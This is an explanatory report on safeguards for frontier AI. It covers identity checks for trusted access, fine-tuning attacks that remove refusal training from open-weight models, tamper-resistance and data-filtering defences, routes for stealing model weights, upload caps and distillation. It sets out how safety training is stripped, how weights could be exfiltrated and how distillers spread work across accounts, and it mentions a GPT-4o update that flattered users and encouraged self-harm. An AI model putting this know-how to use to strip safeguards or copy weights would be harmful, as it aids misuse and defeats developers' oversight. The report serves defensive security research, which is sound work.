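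Stealing a real identity may be easier, because the thief needs only an approved user's login or API key. Anthropic requires organisations to use a second login step and replace API keys at least every seven days. Replacing keys limits how long a stolen one is useful, but the intruder at Hugging Face gathered credentials and spread through the company's systems within a weekend. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest level requires phishing-resistant logins and bans long-lived keys. The caps on users at the higher levels also leave fewer accounts to steal.

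An identity check can't detect a real scientist's hidden purpose. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life-science researchers, including virologists with ties to military institutions. Those who sent the requests tried to conceal the purpose of their work. Verifying the platform would have revealed little about them, and verifying the researchers themselves would have confirmed only their identities. In its cyber programme, Anthropic now requires separate approval for any service offered to customers, and doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users from passing their access on to customers.

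Developers can also avoid some of the identity problem by not giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower if people receive only a specific output, such as a security alert or a patch for a flaw, because they can't steer the model towards something else. Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches, uses Mythos this way. This works for tasks with a predictable result, but an investigator going through logs of an intruder's activity doesn't know in advance what to ask for, and would still need to use the model directly.

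## Fine-tuning away the safeguards of released models

Trusted access and the filters it relaxes work only on requests that pass through the developer's servers. Once anyone can download a model, its only remaining protection is the safeguards trained into its weights, and further training can remove them.

### Why filters don't protect a released model

A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can switch it off. The developer also can't withdraw the model once it is released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned from outside tests that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over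 three million downloads a month.

Refusal training does stay in the weights, but it hides dangerous knowledge without removing it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much it hides. They multiplied a model's accuracy on a quiz about dangerous subjects by the share of harmful requests it answered, then removed the safeguards and recalculated the product. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers was enough to remove the safeguards.

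The difference between the two products grew with model size in both families tested, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. To see why, suppose with invented numbers that a small model gets 40% of the quiz right, a large one gets 80%, and both answer 5% of harmful requests. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.02 and 0.04, so both models look safe. If fine-tuning gets them to answer 95% of harmful requests, the products rise to 0.38 and 0.76. A test of the model as released is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can get from it.

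### Six defences against longer training

Tamper-resistant training is meant to prepare a model for this attack before release. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 such defences and found two main strategies, which they call anchoring and self-destruction. Anchoring aims to stop harmful training from working, while self-destruction lets it work but aims to make the model useless in the process. One self-destruction method, SDD, teaches the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant answers, so that unlearning this habit also damages its ability to follow ordinary instructions.

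Developers of these defences usually test them against an attack of fixed length, but a real attacker can keep training. Zloczower and colleagues therefore applied six defences to four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers, for three passes through the set (3,375 steps). They repeated this at three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, for a total of 72 runs. They also ran the same attacks on the undefended models.

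The researchers measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run. For harmfulness, an automated judge rated the usefulness of the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability was the model's accuracy on 600 general multiple-choice questions. Plotting both shows whether an attacker ends up with a model that is harmful and still capable.

Every one of the 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than it started with. The average rise was 0.372, but the smallest was only 0.022, so "more harmful" covers some trivial changes. These are four of the results at the highest learning rate:

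| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

On Llama-2 with Vaccine, the attacker's model was both more harmful and more capable than the released one. CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse under harmful training, but Zephyr became very harmful and lost only about an eighth of its capability. VAA did ruin Qwen3, whose final score is about what guessing would earn on four-option questions. On Llama-3.1, the defences had no lasting effect. All six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

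Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly delay an attack. Any delay was usually short. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as the undefended model needed.

VAA on Zephyr is the exception. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the defended model scored only 0.425 for capability at release, against 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, so honest users would also have lost more than a third of the model's accuracy. Few developers would want to release that model. Nobody knows whether the defence would survive more than three passes through the data.

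The team ran each attack with a single random seed and used only one dataset. The 72 runs come from only 24 defended models, and the three learning rates are different attacks, not repeats. Every run moved in the same direction, so the general result is unlikely to be luck, but the ranking of the defences could easily change. The team also adapted one defence from a different task and tested none that work mainly by scrambling the model's internal representation of harmful text.

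Defences are also hard to compare across studies because researchers choose different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 models against nine kinds of tampering, describes the result as a reproducibility crisis.

### Why the protection gives way

Every defence in the survey rests on a limited picture of the attacker. VAA, for example, trains the model to keep refusing when its weights shift slightly. In simplified form, this kind of training looks for weights *θ* that keep

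max *L*(*θ* + *δ*), over all changes *δ* no larger than *r*,

as low as possible, where *L* is high when the model stops refusing or loses capability. The training covers changes up to size *r* and does nothing to control what happens beyond it. If each step of an attack moves the weights by *s* in a consistent direction, the attacker leaves the protected region after *r*/*s* steps. With *r* = 1 and *s* = 0.01, that takes 100 steps.

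Other defences simulate an attack during training and penalise the model if the attack succeeds. Booster and CTRAP simulate a single harmful step, whereas the attack in the experiment took 3,375 steps. A developer could simulate a longer attack, but it has to set the length before release, and the attacker chooses how long to train afterwards.

The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The experiment measured harmfulness and capability, but not how far the weights had moved, so it can't show that each defence failed at the edge of its protected region.

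### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological weapons removed. They had a language model compile a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two keywords, which removed roughly one in twelve documents. A milder version used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the keyword filter would have dropped. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

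The team attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text it had removed, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. It reports that earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted tampering better than the alternatives in all but one comparison. The 10,000 steps are the length of the attack, not a measured breaking point. They also aren't comparable to the 3,375 steps in *A Few Steps Further*, because those attacks only had to undo refusals, while these had to teach the model new facts.

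Filtering also remained effective after harmless fine-tuning. When the team trained the models on Wikipedia text, the filtered ones gained no knowledge of biological threats. Under the same training, another safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, quickly stopped working.

Filtering failed as a safeguard when the prompt contained the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. The researchers note that an attacker who can look up the right paper may not need the model much. That is true of single facts, but a model could still help someone combine many papers they only half understand. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but combining fine-tuning with supplied text defeated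 every defence the team tested.

The tests also measured dangerous knowledge only indirectly, by asking fairly weak models multiple-choice questions about harmless but related biology. Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge rather than behaviour. A model can't easily work out the details of a virus it has never read about, but it needs no special facts to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request.

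O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", since anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, which costs $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for each processor. They expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The public questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good data.

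### Later tests of data filtering

Two later studies, on smaller models and other subjects, support filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that after removing individual medical words and phrases from the training data, rather than whole documents, restoring the model's medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning as it did after a leading unlearning method. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines dangerous knowledge to one part of the model during training so that the developer can delete it. Restoring the deleted knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as it did after strict filtering.

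Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added suppression to filtering. They filtered out medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, then interrupted training every 50 steps to train the model to predict some of that text worse. They measured how much medical fine-tuning each model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At one billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for the model with filtering alone. The suppressed model also did slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine that they wanted the model to retain.

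Glarou and Jaggi's 0.10 million tokens can't be compared directly with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the studies measured different things. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, and so predict them better, long before it can answer hard questions about medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also about a seventh of the size. Still, their result shows that a filtered model can recover quickly by one reasonable measure, so filtering doesn't always withstand 300 million tokens of fine-tuning.

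The most serious challenge comes from *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, in which Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the published *Deep Ignorance* models themselves, both filtered and unfiltered. They first applied a preparatory step that took little compute and left the models' answers unchanged. After 293 training steps, the prepared filtered model answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly, about the same as the unprepared unfiltered model (68.9%). Without the preparation, the filtered model reached only 58.5%. A similar step made the unfiltered model learn less readily than the unprepared filtered one, even though nothing had been removed from its training data.

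Rosati and colleagues also explain why a model can lack knowledge and still learn it quickly. For example, a model with a single weight *a* might answer *aX* when the right answer is *X*, where *X* is 1 or −1. At *a* = 0 it always answers zero, which reveals nothing about the right answer. Its error is ½(*a* − 1)², whose slope at *a* = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and makes every answer correct.

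They suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once an attacker prepares the model in this way. Their data don't quite establish that. On questions the models hadn't trained on, which are a better test of knowledge, the prepared filtered model scored 54.0% and the ordinary unfiltered one 60.0%. Three runs of each are too few to tell whether that gap is real or due to chance. The attack was also far shorter than the original one. They accept that filtering can still be useful, but their results undermine the use of slow recovery in one attack as proof that a model will recover slowly in others.

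Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere too. Casper and colleagues cite work in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that it works better when developers remove a whole field of science than a narrow topic. It may be hardest to apply in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

### The cost of training from scratch

Even a perfect safeguard would offer limited protection, because an attacker doesn't have to break it. Let *R* be the cost of removing the safeguard, *T* the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch, and *A* the cost of getting the same help from another available model. The attacker will take the cheapest route, so the safeguard imposes a cost of at most

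min(*R*, *T*, *A*).

Raising *R* above *T* adds no protection, so *T* is an upper limit on useful tamper resistance. The true limit is probably lower, because an attacker who trains a model needs only the abilities relevant to the attack.

Undoing today's safeguards takes far less training than building the model did. The *Deep Ignorance* models trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing suppression took between 1/10,000 and 1/6,000 of the original training at every model size, with no clear trend. Undoing filtering alone took about 1/17,000 for the smallest model and 1/200,000 for the largest. If that pattern continues, filtering alone will offer proportionally less protection for large models, the ones most worth protecting.

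The ceiling is also falling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that hardware costs drop by about 30% a year. It also cites a 280-fold fall in the price of running a model of a given ability over about two years, but notes that the steepest falls have been in running models, not training them. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed, though the rate is much less certain. The table's faster case assumes that they cut it by two-thirds each year, on top of the hardware savings. The first row puts the cost of the *Deep Ignorance* model at 1,800 times that of the $136 attack, or about $245,000.

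| Cost to train from scratch today | In three years, cheaper hardware only | In three years, better methods too |
|---|---|---|
| $245,000 | $84,000 | $3,100 |
| $10 million | $3.4 million | $127,000 |

Suppose a developer wants to deter anyone with less than $10,000 to spend, for three years. In the faster case, no safeguard on the smaller model could do this, because by then an attacker could train a replacement for $3,100. Training a replacement for the larger model would still cost far more than $10,000, but it is hard to build a safeguard that costs anywhere near as much to remove. Even if only hardware gets cheaper, removing the safeguard would have to cost about $29,000 today to still cost $10,000 in three years. That is over 200 times the computing cost of the *Deep Ignorance* attack. An attacker's spending on data and expertise would make up some of the difference, and those costs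 may not fall with the price of hardware.

*A* will often be the lowest of the three costs. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) complain in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can release, with hardly any testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Open-weight models follow closed ones so closely that an unprotected equivalent may appear long before anyone has reason to train one.

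### Whether to release the weights

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights may move the risk somewhere less visible. Most countries can't train advanced models. He cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the processors AI needs. For the rest, downloading a model and adapting it locally is one of the few ways to avoid sending their data to foreign companies. If they lose that option, he expects people to turn to informal channels and providers outside Western regulation, where nobody is checking. He also notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models. Researchers compromised the safety training of one through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. He favours open weights combined with controls built into the chips that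 run them.

His argument about dependence is strong. The evidence that risk moves elsewhere is weaker, because it comes mostly from chip smuggling and employees using forbidden chatbots, not from restrictions on weights. The comparison with closed models is also limited, because a company can monitor its fine-tuning service or shut it down. But open weights help defenders, as they did when Hugging Face investigated its break-in. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones.

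Özcan and colleagues want developers to release models more openly the safer they have shown those models to be. Most models could still be free to download. If a model exceeds an agreed danger threshold but has clear scientific value, they propose giving the weights only to researchers with verified credentials, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with patient data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use the model without obtaining its weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open access, which would leave most of the world without them. They don't think licence terms can replace these restrictions, citing reports that the Chinese military used Meta's models despite an explicit ban.

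Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time to find faults, but if one vetted researcher leaks the weights, the effect is the same as publishing them. A trial on the developer's servers shows how people use the model, but not what they could do by retraining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the further risk that attackers will use open weights to find flaws in similar closed models.

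Gomes wants both openness and safeguards, and so do Özcan and colleagues. They differ mainly over what would happen if a developer withheld a model. If a comparable model will be available next month anyway, waiting adds little protection and considerably disadvantages legitimate users. But if the model offers help with biological weapons that is unavailable elsewhere, even a year's delay could matter greatly.

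### How long the safeguard has to last

Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with a rough biology filter and improve it later, but a developer releasing weights has to decide before release how long the safeguard must hold and against which attackers.

Whether to release a model's weights depends first on what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers be required to test models under hostile fine-tuning before release and give auditors full access to the weights. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models this way. If the model without its safeguards adds little to what attackers already have, the safeguards hardly matter and the developer can release the weights.

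Otherwise the safeguard has to last until the same help is available elsewhere, or until other defences, such as patched software or better screening of DNA orders, have made that help less dangerous. This may take months for help with finding ordinary software flaws, but it could take many years for help with biological weapons. No published experiment supports a claim that a safeguard would last that many years.

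O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models in August 2025, and a preparatory step that weakened the models' apparent resistance appeared 14 months later. That step works on every copy downloaded in the meantime. Test results from the day of release are therefore closer to an upper limit on a safeguard's strength than to a forecast of it. If a model would be seriously dangerous without its safeguards, and those safeguards have been tested only by a few days of attempted fine-tuning, the developer should keep the weights on its own servers.

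## Protecting weights from theft and copying

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can keep repairing the model's safeguards, but only until someone steals the weights. Anthropic says its defences should stop criminals and most other thieves, but it doesn't promise to stop a state that targets it specifically. Rivals can also copy much of what a model does without the weights, by sending it questions.

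### RAND's attack routes and security levels

The scale that Anthropic and several of its critics use comes from RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
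| Undermining the access system | A hidden way in, built into the login software |
| Bypassing the security system | Finding another, less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | Distillation, or a prompt that makes the system run code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
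| Supply chain | Tampering with equipment or code from a supplier |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, or getting a spy hired |

Attackers have already used most of these routes against other targets, and some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Securing one route well doesn't make up for leaving another weak, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician. Eight of the routes are probably available to states but not to criminals, and a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

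RAND's five security levels are meant to stop progressively stronger kinds of attackers, and each level adds measures to those of the levels below it. The table lists some of these additions.

| Level | Attackers | Access to the weights | Hardware and buildings | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log | A cloud provider's ordinary data centre | Basic security training |
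| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, physical login keys | Guards and visitor checks | Regular training, drills to find people who ignore the rules |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that resists copying | Dedicated machines, sweeps for hidden devices | A programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Special hardware at every outside connection | Caps on outgoing data built into hardware | Occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors |
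| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who has access | A completely isolated network | Personal protection for executives and key staff |

Up to SL2, most of the measures are good practice for any careful company. SL3 is the first level that protects against insiders, largely by reducing how many people can reach the weights. At SL4, the developer builds the most important rules into hardware instead of trusting software or general-purpose machines to enforce them. This may mean redesigning the data centre. One such measure is confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data even while a processor is working on it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would help, but in 2024 it wasn't ready for live use.

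SL5 also calls for protection equivalent to that for top-secret material and eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. RAND wrote that nobody could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to the low tens of people, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

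The levels depend on what attackers can do, so a developer whose defenses stay the same can drop to a lower level as attackers improve. RAND's feasibility estimates are based on the attack methods of 2024, and its researchers expected new ones. Each estimate also covers only a single operation, so an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed than the estimate suggests.

### What developers have committed to

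In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish is a former member of Anthropic's security team and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. His guess was informed, but it dates from February 2024. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, and they do, so the public evidence is mostly policies, which describe what a company intends to stop.

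Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes it as suitable against sophisticated attackers other than states. Under the policy Anthropic adopted that month, the standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It doesn't cover attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically, or by about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic expected security and related work to need 5–10% of its staff.

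This is close to SL3, except in its treatment of insiders. Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025, when Anthropic widened the exclusion to all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders. Under a footnote's definition, sophisticated insiders include anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. The standard therefore covers employees only if they would first have to break into those systems.

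Anthropic called this a minor revision, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the reasoning in its changelog. The company was mainly concerned that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to make chemical or biological weapons, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model.

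Both points are weaker than they look. A thief who publishes the file gives everyone an unguarded model permanently, whereas a developer can block a jailbreak. The standard is supposed to stop criminal gangs, but a gang that takes over an engineer's computer gets the engineer's permissions, so a defence that can't stop the engineer may not stop the gang. The known leaks also came through people who were allowed to access the models. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Meta's first Llama model spread online after the company gave it to researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model the customer was trying out.

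The revision narrowed what Anthropic promises, which may differ from what it does. In the same month, Anthropic reported that its protections included two-party authorisation, which prevents one person from completing a sensitive action alone. This defends against insiders, including those the standard doesn't cover.

*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* also argues that the exclusion for insiders may not cover the staff of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, because they don't work for Anthropic. The standard would then require Anthropic to withstand attacks by people who control the machines its models run on. Others read the May revision as excluding these people too. Under either reading, a developer that rents its machines depends on the security of the company that owns them. Anthropic is now building its own data centres, and in October 2026 it added their physical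 security to its goals.

Anthropic now recommends protections against stronger attackers, but doesn't promise to provide them. Its 2026 policy suggests security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate the work of top research teams. The policy presents this as advice to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company also dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't put required protections in place, but didn't lower any existing protections.

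Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause, the developers with the weakest protections will determine how fast the field moves. The argument partly applies to theft too, since a thief who wants a leading model will steal it from the developer with the weakest security. It doesn't hold when one developer is clearly ahead. As long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, it still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

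Anthropic also publishes progress reports. It wants to complete a strong majority of the items on an internal list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to learn how much the security would slow people down, and it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. It gave no figure for the slowdown and hadn't concentrated on the physical protections that isolated environments would need.

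Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* in early 2025 that some AI companies admitted they couldn't yet stop sophisticated state attackers but were gradually working towards it. He wrote that others didn't even aim to stop such attackers.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are much larger than passwords or ideas, which makes them easier to protect by limiting outgoing data. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt suggested capping the total data that can leave the servers running a model. If the cap holds, even an attacker with complete control of those servers can copy the weights only slowly. The attacker must not be able to change the cap from those servers, so RAND's SL4 calls for building it into hardware. Anthropic's 2025 protections included controls on outgoing data.

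Suppose the weights take up one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and the cap is 100 kilobytes (10⁵ bytes) a second. Copying the file takes 10¹² / 10⁵ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. If the thief first compresses the file to half its size, copying takes about 58 days.

More generally, let *S* be the size of the file, *q* the fraction that remains after compression, *r* the cap on each exit and *n* the number of exits the thief can use at once. The time needed is

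*qS* / (*nr*).

| Situation | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| One exit, no compression | 116 days |
| One exit, compressed to half | 58 days |
| One exit, compressed to a quarter | 29 days |
| Ten exits, compressed to half | 5.8 days |

An exact copy of the weights is hard to compress much, but a thief may accept a less precise one. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. Sending the weights out by several routes helps the thief even more, and a large developer has copies of its model in many places. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can intervene.

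The cap also has to leave room for customers' traffic. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second lets out 8.64 gigabytes a day, or about 1.4 billion words at six bytes a word. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day, roughly 70 times as much. A total cap high enough for that much text would let a thief take a terabyte in under two days, if the thief could use all of it. Dividing the traffic among many data centres allows a lower cap at each, but this helps only if the thief can't get into them all.

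RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different systems, because a model that serves a few hundred researchers can operate under a far lower cap than one with hundreds of millions of users.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests a way to lower the cap without cutting off customers. Text compresses much better than weights do, so compressing the answers lets the same service run under a lower cap. The strongest models could send out even less if a weaker model wrote the full answers and sent questions to the stronger one, whose replies could contain only a limited number of bits.

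A thief can also hide pieces of the weights in answers that look ordinary, which a cap can't detect. *Verifying LLM Inference* therefore proposes checking whether the outputs really came from the model. Anthropic has built a prototype that does this on live traffic. As an illustration, if such checks kept hidden data to 1% of the allowance and the thief couldn't interfere with them, the 116 days in the example would become about 32 years.

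The cap doesn't help if someone carries a storage drive out of the building, if an insider can raise the cap, if an unprotected server holds another copy, or if the developer moves weights between sites over a connection the cap doesn't cover. Slowing a theft is also of limited use unless somebody notices it. RAND reports that the most advanced intruders usually go undiscovered for years, so a theft lasting 116 days could easily finish before anyone sees it.

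### How long weights need protecting

A cap on how fast data can be copied can make theft pointless if the weights are no longer worth having by the time the copy finishes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by about four months. The AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks. After that, the thief could download a comparable open-weight model instead.

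The next table gives the thief's head start, which is the time from finishing the copy until a comparable open-weight model appears. The figures are for a theft that begins on the day the closed model is released.

| Time to copy | Open models trail by four months | Open models trail by seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 116 days | 6 days | 97 days |
| 58 days | 64 days | 155 days |
| 5.8 days | 116 days | 207 days |

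With a four-month lag, stealing the uncompressed file gains a thief less than a week, which hardly justifies a major operation. Compressing the file by half gains two months. The thief can also start before the release, because the weights exist before the public can use the model, and starting two months earlier adds two months to every figure in the table.

The average lag between open-weight and closed models may understate what a closed model's weights are worth to a state, because the average covers many tasks and the state may want the model for just one. An open-weight model could match a closed one on most tests and still trail it by years in the ability that made the closed model dangerous. The AI Security Institute's estimate covers only cyber tasks, so it doesn't show how long a lead in biology would last.

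A short lead can also have lasting effects. A state with two months' exclusive use of the best model for finding software flaws could stockpile flaws to use long after others have caught up. RAND notes that attackers often know about flaws years before anyone reports them.

The weights file is also worth more to a state than the answers an ordinary customer can buy. Once the state has removed the safeguards, it can run the model without the developer logging its use, and train it further on secret data. It also avoids most of the cost of training the original model. RAND cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens.

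A lead would become much more valuable if models could automate AI research, because whoever had the best model could use it to build the next one. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. At that point, anyone who waited four months for an open-weight equivalent might fall much more than four months behind.

The lag could also grow if the few companies that give away strong models stop for commercial or political reasons. Before relaxing protection of an old model's weights, a developer should therefore check that an available model matches its dangerous abilities, instead of assuming that one will after four months.

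### Copying through the API

Distillation avoids the file altogether. The copier sends a large set of questions to the target model, saves the answers, and trains another model, called the student, to produce the same ones. For an answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces

−Σ log *q*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁),

where *x* is the question and *q* is the probability that the student gives to each token of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it. If the student gives the next token a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the total (using natural logarithms). Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts this to 0.69. Repeating the adjustment over millions of answers makes the student respond more and more like the target. If the target reveals its reasoning, the student can learn from those steps too.

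RAND lists distillation separately from model extraction, in which an attacker uses answers from the API to work out some or all of the model's weights. Brundage regards extraction as a technical problem that better API design can probably solve. Distillation is harder to prevent because it uses the same answers that customers pay for.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. That month, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its Gemini model's reasoning. Anthropic and Google produced these figures themselves, and both have a commercial interest in restricting their rivals.

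RAND's SL3 includes limits on how much each account can use a model, but attackers can get around them by spreading the work over many accounts. In Anthropic's figures, the accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repeated requests for the model to spell out its reasoning. It also shares technical signs of these campaigns with other AI companies.

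Stricter detection will flag some honest customers, because a company testing Claude on thousands of similar questions can look much like a copier. Copiers also adapt quickly. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Securing the weight file doesn't stop this kind of copying. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 words, the answers would total about 96 gigabytes, which could be sent out in 11 days even under the 100-kilobyte cap. Checking that outputs came from the model wouldn't help either, because these outputs are genuine.

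How much a copier gains is less clear. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate it. He hadn't seen anyone prove that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on OpenAI's answers, but he points out that even if it did, R1 performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. A distilled model also gets little direct training on subjects that the original's filters block. But it can be useful without matching the original, and if its developer publishes the weights, everyone else benefits too. Distillation may therefore be one reason that open-weight models are only slightly behind closed ones.

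In October 2024, Anthropic also narrowed its promise to protect models against distillation. It stopped covering models under its basic security standard, ASL-2, because they hadn't reached potentially harmful levels of capability. That makes sense for safety, but a developer can still lose customers when someone copies a harmless model.

### Whether developers can stop leading states

Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomers" for people who think developers can't protect AI systems from the most capable states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. He disagrees with them but takes their case seriously. An attacker needs only one route that the defender has failed to block. Attackers may also spend enormous sums. Stuxnet, the malware used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose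 intellectual property alone cost the United States more than $50 billion. Chinese attackers still stole many of the plans, partly by getting in through less secure suppliers.

The harm to research is at least as serious an objection. Leading companies are only months apart, so one that halved its speed to improve security would soon fall behind. Researchers who found the security rules intolerable could move to a competitor. Requiring government security clearances would exclude many of the foreign citizens these companies depend on. Ladish cites RAND's suggestion that the research and development needed for SL5 might take up to five years, though he doesn't know whether that is right. His own rough guess is that SL5 would take about a third of a company's budget, which would make it hard to compete with rivals that didn't spend as much.

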